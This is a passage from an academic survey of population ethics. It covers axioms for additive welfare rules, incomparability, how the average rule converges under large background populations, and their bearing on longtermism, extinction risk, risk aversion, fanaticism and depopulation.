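A simple case shows how the axioms rule out aversion to risk. Suppose Ann exists only in state 1, at 10. Bob exists in both states and gets 10 in one and 0 in the other. If his good state is state 2, the total is 10 in each state. If it is state 1, the total is 20 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The sixth axiom implies that it cannot matter which state is Bob's good one, because his chances are the same and Ann is unaffected.

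A society that is averse to risk over totals prefers the first arrangement. If it maximizes the expected square root of the total, for instance, the values are about 3.16 and 2.24. A society that gives the worse state twice the weight of the better one agrees, with values of 10 and about 6.67. Both must reject the axiom. If society ranks prospects by the expectation of φ(total), the axiom requires

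φ(10) + φ(10) = φ(20) + φ(0)

and the same condition for other numbers makes φ linear.

The axiom therefore excludes the view that a bad life for Bob matters more when nobody else is doing well. Someone who holds that view will find the axiom about as questionable as assuming expected value. The axiom is more useful for undecided people, because they can judge a specific case in which only one person is affected and that person's chances stay the same. The paper suggests that the axiom may be the weakest that can exclude the expected average rule. The other five axioms are consistent with that rule, and the sixth would be too weak to exclude it if it used statewise dominance for individuals instead of stochastic dominance.

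### Are all populations comparable?

Many philosophers would question the completeness axiom first. They doubt that populations of different sizes are always comparable, often because they doubt there is one correct critical level. Gustafsson and colleagues reply that incomplete rankings typically lead to inconsistent choices over time or to money pumps, which are series of individually acceptable trades that leave someone worse off. They add that incompleteness would have unattractive practical consequences. For instance, climate mitigation might not be better than a large rise in temperature, simply because different people would exist. They also note that policy analysts ordinarily assume such outcomes are comparable.

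The climate example is a strong objection to the view that populations of different sizes are never comparable, but a weaker one to more moderate views. Suppose that every critical level from 0 to 2 is acceptable, and that one outcome is better than another if and only if it is better at all of those levels. Adding a person at 1 to ten people at 5 then makes the outcome neither better nor worse nor equally good. But eleven people at 8 are better than ten people at 5 at every level in the range, so populations of different sizes can still be comparable when the difference in welfare is large.

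Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, examine how much incompleteness can remain. They allow society to have a set of value functions, and count one prospect as better than another only if its expected value is at least as high on every function and higher on some. They combine this with an axiom called Personal Good, which applies when each possible person has the same chance of existing in both prospects. If each person also has the same chance of each utility level when they exist, the prospects are equally good. If some people have better chances in one prospect and everyone else's chances are the same, that prospect is better.

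Given these assumptions, some basic axioms, and complete comparisons for a fixed population, all the value functions must belong to the ECLGU family and share the same g. They can differ only in their critical levels, which rules out a compromise between the total and average rules.

A further axiom, Negative Dominance, removes the range as well. It requires that one prospect not be better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any of the other's. Suppose again that the range runs from 0 to 2 and that g leaves utilities unchanged. In the first prospect, Ann certainly exists at 1, and there is an even chance that Bob and Carol both exist at 1.1 or that neither exists. In the second, Ann certainly exists at 1, and exactly one of Bob and Carol, with equal chance, also exists at 1.

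By Personal Good, the first prospect is better, because Bob and Carol each have a half chance of existing either way and would have slightly better lives. But the second prospect always contains two people at 1, and neither outcome of the first is comparable with that outcome. Three people are better than these two at a critical level of 0 and worse at 2, and the reverse holds for one person. So by Negative Dominance, the first prospect is not better. The conflict disappears only if there is a single critical level.

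Lederman and colleagues argue that it is hard to explain how a prospect could be better when none of its outcomes is. But a supporter of the range can explain this. The first prospect's expected value is 2.1 − 2c and the second's is 2 − 2c, so the first is better by 0.1 whatever the correct level is. This seems a good reason to doubt Negative Dominance rather than the range. Even with a range, as the paper stresses, each value function is still additive, so rejecting completeness does not make the average rule admissible.

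The paper also considers more radical responses. One is to deny that the same person can exist in different possible outcomes, in which case Personal Good would never apply. Another is to hold that the value of populations is more basic than the value of lotteries, so principles about lotteries cannot determine how valuable a population is.

### Another route without expected utility

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, had already generalized Harsanyi's theorem without assuming expected utility for individuals or for society. They start from a single ranking of the gambles that individuals can face, which need not be complete or continuous. For a fixed population, they add three axioms:

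- Only the chances that each individual faces matter to the social ranking.
- If everyone is sure to be equally well off, the social ranking agrees with the individual one.
- Exchanging people's positions makes no difference, even within one part of a larger lottery.

Together these imply that society should rank prospects as if one person had an equal chance of being each member of the population. For example, comparing two people at ½ with one person at 1 and another at 0 means comparing ½ for certain with an even chance of 1 or 0.

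The result depends on how the individual ranking treats that gamble. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that if it ranks gambles only by stochastic dominance, the two outcomes are not comparable. Under their own theorem the outcomes are comparable, and the more equal one ranks higher if g is concave. If the individual ranking is complete but gives extra weight to bad results, the approach of McCarthy and colleagues can lead to social rankings that look egalitarian and are not additive, so McCarthy and colleagues call the rankings "quasi utilitarian." If the individual ranking also satisfies the main independence axiom of expected utility theory, the social ranking again follows the expected total.

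McCarthy and colleagues' first axiom directly implies that Myerson's two prospects are equally good, and their extension to variable populations needs a condition that compares risky existence with non-existence. Gustafsson and colleagues' theorem needs neither assumption, but it requires statewise dominance and a complete ranking of certain outcomes.

### Removing the freedom in g

Like the earlier theorems, this one does not determine g. Its numbers for lifetime utility represent little more than an ordering, so a statement such as "g is concave" has no ethical meaning until something else fixes the scale. Alexandrie (2025), in *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited*, fixes it by assuming that lifetime well-being is the integral of a person's momentary utility over time, so two years at a momentary utility of 3 contribute as much as three years at 2. Alexandrie combines this assumption with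 weak anonymity and dominance axioms to derive the classical utilitarian sum, with no transformation, and presents the result as immune to the main ethical objections to earlier axiomatizations.

If a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse order, lifetime well-being is not simply the integral of well-being at each moment. Gustafsson and colleagues reinterpret their theorem by replacing states with periods of time, which gives a sum over people and periods like those macroeconomists use to evaluate growth and climate policy. This reinterpretation has a similar limitation, as they acknowledge, because anyone who values the pattern of a life over time may reject the reinterpreted axioms.

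## What the theorems imply about extinction and the long-term future

Additive rules have some of their most striking implications for choices that affect whether humanity survives, because every future life changes the sum. The theorems therefore bear on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be among today's main moral priorities. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) defends the stronger view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people now face.

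### The argument for reducing extinction risk

Applied to extinction, the longtermist argument has five premises:

1. The value of an outcome is a sum over people, and a life counts equally whenever someone lives it.
2. The value of an uncertain prospect is its expected value.
3. Future lives would, on average, be above the critical level c.
4. If humanity survives, there may be a vast number of future lives.
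5. People alive today can change the chance of survival.

If all five hold, a tiny reduction in extinction risk can be worth more than a large benefit to everyone now alive.

The theorems support only additivity and expected value. They assume equal weight for later lives through Anonymity. Greaves and MacAskill's argument for longtermism depends on this assumption, since they concede that even a modest discount on future welfare would defeat it. The theorems leave the critical level c open, and the size of the future and our influence over it are empirical questions.

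The theorems seem to have had a mostly indirect role in the debate over extinction and the long-term future. Greaves and MacAskill assume expected total utilitarianism for simplicity and do not derive it from axioms. Tarsney and Thomas cite the 2005 book by Blackorby and colleagues to justify expected value under critical-level rules. Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023) cites Spears and Zuber's working paper, but only in a footnote listing arguments for additive views.

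Greaves and MacAskill's case consists mainly of estimates. They compare three ways of reducing catastrophic risk with distributing bed nets against malaria, which saves about 0.025 lives per $100 in the near term. The table gives their estimates of lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 under three assumptions about the expected number of future lives.

| Program | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
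|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Assuming 10¹⁴ future lives, only spending on AI safety does better than spending on bed nets. This comparison assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence that AI safety spending is cost-effective.

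The AI case also depends less on the critical level, c. In some AI scenarios, a very large population exists whether or not things go badly, and the outcomes differ in how well those people live. If the number of people is the same either way, c cancels out.

### One choice under different rules

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Suppose 10¹¹ people have lived so far, including the 10¹⁰ now alive, each with a lifetime utility of 40. The risk of extinction is 20%. If humanity survives, another 10¹⁶ people will live, each with a lifetime utility of 50. Option A lowers the risk by one in a million, and option B raises the utility of everyone now alive by 1.

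| Rule | Gain from A | Gain from B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 5 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ | A |
| Critical level, c = 60 | −10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ | B |
| Expected average | 0.00001 | 0.02 | B |

Option A, which lowers the risk of extinction, adds 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, and the total rule counts each as 50. With a critical level c of 60, each of those lives counts as −10, so A makes things worse. A is better than B, which helps people already alive, only if c is below 49. If c is between 49 and 50, A still improves things, but less than B does.

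A still beats B if we give priority to the worse off. If g is the square root and c is zero, A's advantage grows from 50:1 to about 90:1, because a concave g reduces the value of a rise from 40 to 41 by a larger factor than the value of a whole life at 50.

The average rule favors B by 2,000 to 1. Survival raises the average from 40 to almost 50, however many people follow, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth only 0.00001. B's value comes almost entirely from the possibility of extinction, which has a 20% chance. If extinction happens, the living are a tenth of everyone who ever existed, so B raises the average by 0.1, and a 20% chance of that is worth 0.02.

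### How a large background population changes the average rule

The comparison so far has left out everyone except humans. Tarsney and Thomas show that the average rule behaves like an additive one when a large enough population exists at the same welfare levels whatever we do. Let this background population have N members with average welfare c, and let the choice add n other people. The overall average is then

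c + Σ(uᵢ − c)/(N + n)

where the sum covers only the n added people. If N is far larger than n under every option, the denominator hardly varies, and the average rule ranks the options by Σ(uᵢ − c). This is critical-level utilitarianism with c set by the background.

If we add 10²⁰ background lives at welfare level 40 to the example, A raises the expected average by about 10⁻⁹ and B by about 10⁻¹⁰. The average rule then values A about ten times as much as B. A critical-level rule with c = 40 gives the same ratio.

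EEDE converges similarly. As a background population with a fixed distribution of welfare grows, EEDE approaches Σ[g(uᵢ) − g(e)], where e is the welfare level that would be as good as that distribution if everyone had it. This is an ECLGU rule, so an egalitarian who rejects the Spears–Zuber axioms may still have to act much as if they were true. Variable-value rules also converge with critical-level utilitarianism, though Tarsney and Thomas cannot give a general figure for how large the background population must be. Rank-discounted rules whose weights shrink towards zero by a constant factor instead approach a rule that gives the worse off absolute priority, which no sum of utilities can represent.

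Whether the real background is large enough depends mostly on animals. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and they think the average welfare of wild animals is probably close to zero. With a background average of zero, the average rule in the example switches from B to A at about 4 × 10¹³ background lives. The mammals exceed this number if each counts as much as a person, or even if a typical one counts a fiftieth as much. If they count in proportion to both lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the total falls to about 10¹³, and B remains better.

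Tarsney and Thomas's illustration also shows a middle range. In it, 10¹⁰ people are alive now at welfare 1, another 10¹⁷ could live in the future at welfare 2, the chance of extinction is even, and the background average is zero. With 10²⁰ background lives, the average rule would justify a loss of up to 2% of the present generation's welfare to cut extinction risk by one in a billion. With 10¹³, the limit falls to about 0.0004%. This is still 2,000 times the limit with no background, but it depends on the size of the background, not on how many people the future could hold.

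A supporter of the average rule could exclude the past and distant galaxies by averaging only over lives that our choices could affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this puts people with the same values and information in conflict. Suppose Ann first chooses between a person at 0, whose life ends before Bob decides, and a person at −1, who lives later. Bob then chooses between adding three people at 5 and adding one at 6. If Ann picks the person at 0, Bob ignores that life and adds the one person at 6, for an average of 3 from Ann's point of view. If she picks the person at −1, Bob counts that life and adds the three people, for an average of 3.5. Ann therefore picks the worse life, although both would prefer the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome.

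The convergence result makes the longtermist argument less dependent on the theorems, because people who reject additivity may still reach similar conclusions. But extinction is not always bad under non-additive rules. In the example, the average rule counts human survival as a loss if the background population consists mainly of alien civilizations with average welfare above 50.

### Aversion to catastrophe

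Many people think a risk of extinction is worse than the expected loss of lives suggests. In 2008, Zuber and the economist Antoine Bommier examined whether such preferences could reconcile discounting with fairness between generations. ECLGU excludes these preferences when they take the form of aversion to risk in population size, or in the sum whose expected value it maximizes.

The intuition behind catastrophe aversion may come partly from picturing extinction as an empty world. If a population includes everyone who ever exists, as Spears and Zuber prefer, the extinction outcome in the example still contains 10¹¹ lives. An additive rule also counts the loss of all 10¹⁶ future lives in full, so supporters of catastrophe aversion have to explain why that loss should count for more.

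Such aversion also need not favor preventing extinction. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that it strengthens their case because their proposals reduce catastrophic risks. But if society maximizes the expected square root of the total in the example, A's advantage over B falls from 50 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. B adds welfare if humanity dies out, which is when the total is lowest and extra welfare counts most. Excluding past people would lower that total further and make B better than A by more than 2 to 1. A society with this attitude would therefore need to know how many people have already lived before deciding whether to prioritize preventing extinction.

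An exponential rule, which maximizes the expectation of −e^(−kT), where T is the total, avoids this dependence on the past. As k rises from zero, A's lead over B first grows to about 70 to 1, which supports Greaves and MacAskill, but then shrinks until the rule ranks B higher.

### Risk aversion and the worst possible future

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) accepts the longtermist's total utilitarian values and changes only the treatment of risk. Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability and good outcomes less. In the version below, a person would accept 35 units for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing.

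| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 0.00001 | 0.00000003 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 0.0000001 | 0.00000015 |

The happy future is a hundred times likelier than the miserable one, so preventing extinction has positive expected value. But after the risk-averse rule's weighting, the miserable future counts about five times as much as the happy one. Reducing the chance of extinction makes both long futures more likely, so the rule implies that doing so is worse than doing nothing, and that increasing the chance of extinction is better.

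Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who are not themselves risk-averse, arguing that choices made for others should give extra weight to the risk-averse among them. A mountain guide, for example, should turn back if three of eight climbers would refuse a dangerous section. Pettigrew does not recommend acting on the argument and leaves open whether it instead discredits the longtermist's values.

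Without the miserable future, extinction would be the worst outcome in the model, and the same risk aversion would favor preventing it. If art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, this degree of risk aversion no longer favors extinction. The same risk aversion also tends to favor the longtermist's spending if enough of the money goes into making a long future better, not just more likely.

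One objection to a risk-averse social rule is that it can overrule everyone's preferences. Pettigrew replies that expected total utilitarianism can too. Suppose Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is risk-averse. In the first prospect, Ann gets 12 or −8 on a coin toss and Bob gets 0. In the second, Bob faces that gamble and Ann gets 1. Both prefer the first prospect, but expected total utilitarianism ranks the second higher because its total is higher however the coin lands.

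This reply counters the principle that unanimous preferences should decide, but not the dominance axiom of Gustafsson and colleagues, which compares people's chances rather than their preferences. A risk-averse society that follows Buchak's theory still violates that axiom.

### Tiny probabilities of vast populations

Expected value can also favor gambles that are very unlikely to succeed. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it almost certainly saves nobody. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

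Their main reply uses work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which considers a sequence of gambles. The first gives a good outcome for certain, and each later one offers a far more valuable prize with a slightly lower probability. Someone who always moves to the next gamble ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. To avoid this, they must hold that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight fall in its probability.

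Greaves and MacAskill add that the probabilities may not be so extreme for a whole society. They think $1 billion spent on AI safety might have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets to avoid much smaller risks. They concede that the reply is weaker for an individual donor, whose $10,000 might change the risk by only one in ten billion.

The theorems cover only prospects with finitely many outcomes. They do not settle how to value a prospect with a half chance of two good lives, a quarter chance of four, an eighth chance of eight and so on, for which the expected number of lives is infinite. But this restriction does not avoid fanaticism, since the choice between a thousand and a quintillion lives has only a few outcomes. Under any ECLGU rule, a large enough population above the critical level can make up for any nonzero probability, however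 small.

The average rule still differs from the total rule here, even with a huge background population. With 10²⁰ background lives at 40, a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of creating people at 50 can raise the expected average by at most 10⁻¹⁴, however many people there would be. Option B raises it by about 10⁻¹⁰, so the average rule ranks B above the gamble. The total rule ranks the gamble above B once the possible population exceeds 2 × 10²³. Tarsney and Thomas's result is consistent with this, because the background size it requires depends on the populations being compared.

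### How many future people should we expect?

Two chapters in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, question the demographic assumptions. Geruso and Spears's *With a Whimper*, a 2023 draft of their chapter, starts from MacAskill's illustration in which ten billion people at a time live on Earth for 500 million years, for a total of about 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives. Geruso and Spears calculate that if fertility everywhere settled at the 2020 US level of 1.66 children per woman, there would be fewer than 30 billion future births, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350.

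Geruso and Spears worry that a few centuries of low fertility could leave a population too small to sustain a complex economy or survive a disaster, though they do not expect this decline to continue until only one couple remains. They cite a projection with a 90% chance that global fertility stays below replacement until 2300, and they note that no country with low fertility has yet returned to a sustained rate high enough to prevent decline.

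If only 30 billion more people were to live in the invented example, B would be worth more than 6,000 times as much as A under the total rule. But A needs only 2 × 10¹⁴ expected future lives to match B, and a 2% chance of 10¹⁶ lives is enough. Depopulation therefore weakens the case for A but doesn't defeat it, unless the chance of a future that large is below 2%. Depopulation also gives longtermists a reason to study fertility, although Geruso and Spears know of no policy that reliably raises it.

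Alexandrie and Eden grant that value is additive and that the future may be vast, but they question whether extinction is special among catastrophes. The usual argument that it is, which goes back to Parfit, is that killing everyone is far worse than killing 99% of people because the survivors could repopulate the world. They divide the percentage of all present and future lives that a catastrophe would eliminate by the percentage of current lives it would eliminate. This ratio is 1 for extinction. It is lower for a smaller catastrophe if the population recovers, but not if the loss is permanent.

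Whether a population recovers from a large loss depends on why people have children. If scarce natural resources limit population, survivors have more resources each and have larger families until numbers recover. If social norms determine family size, a population that falls by half stays half as large as it would have been. In a standard economic model by Gary Becker and Robert Barro, fewer workers mean higher wages, so parents give up more income when they spend time on children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration of this model, losses of more than about 13% of the population grow larger in the long run. If a war destroyed half of the world's people and half of its capital, wages and family size would not change, so the population would not recover.

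On this basis, and using Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10²⁴ future lives, Alexandrie and Eden estimate that combining bed nets with enough investment to keep capital per person constant would save about 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives per $100. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for pandemic prevention, but only about a quarter of their estimate for AI safety. The calculation assumes that the Barro–Becker model holds indefinitely, which Alexandrie and Eden find questionable. Their argument is more convincing as a challenge to the assumption of recovery, and Geruso and Spears's data support that challenge because they show no sustained rebound from low fertility.
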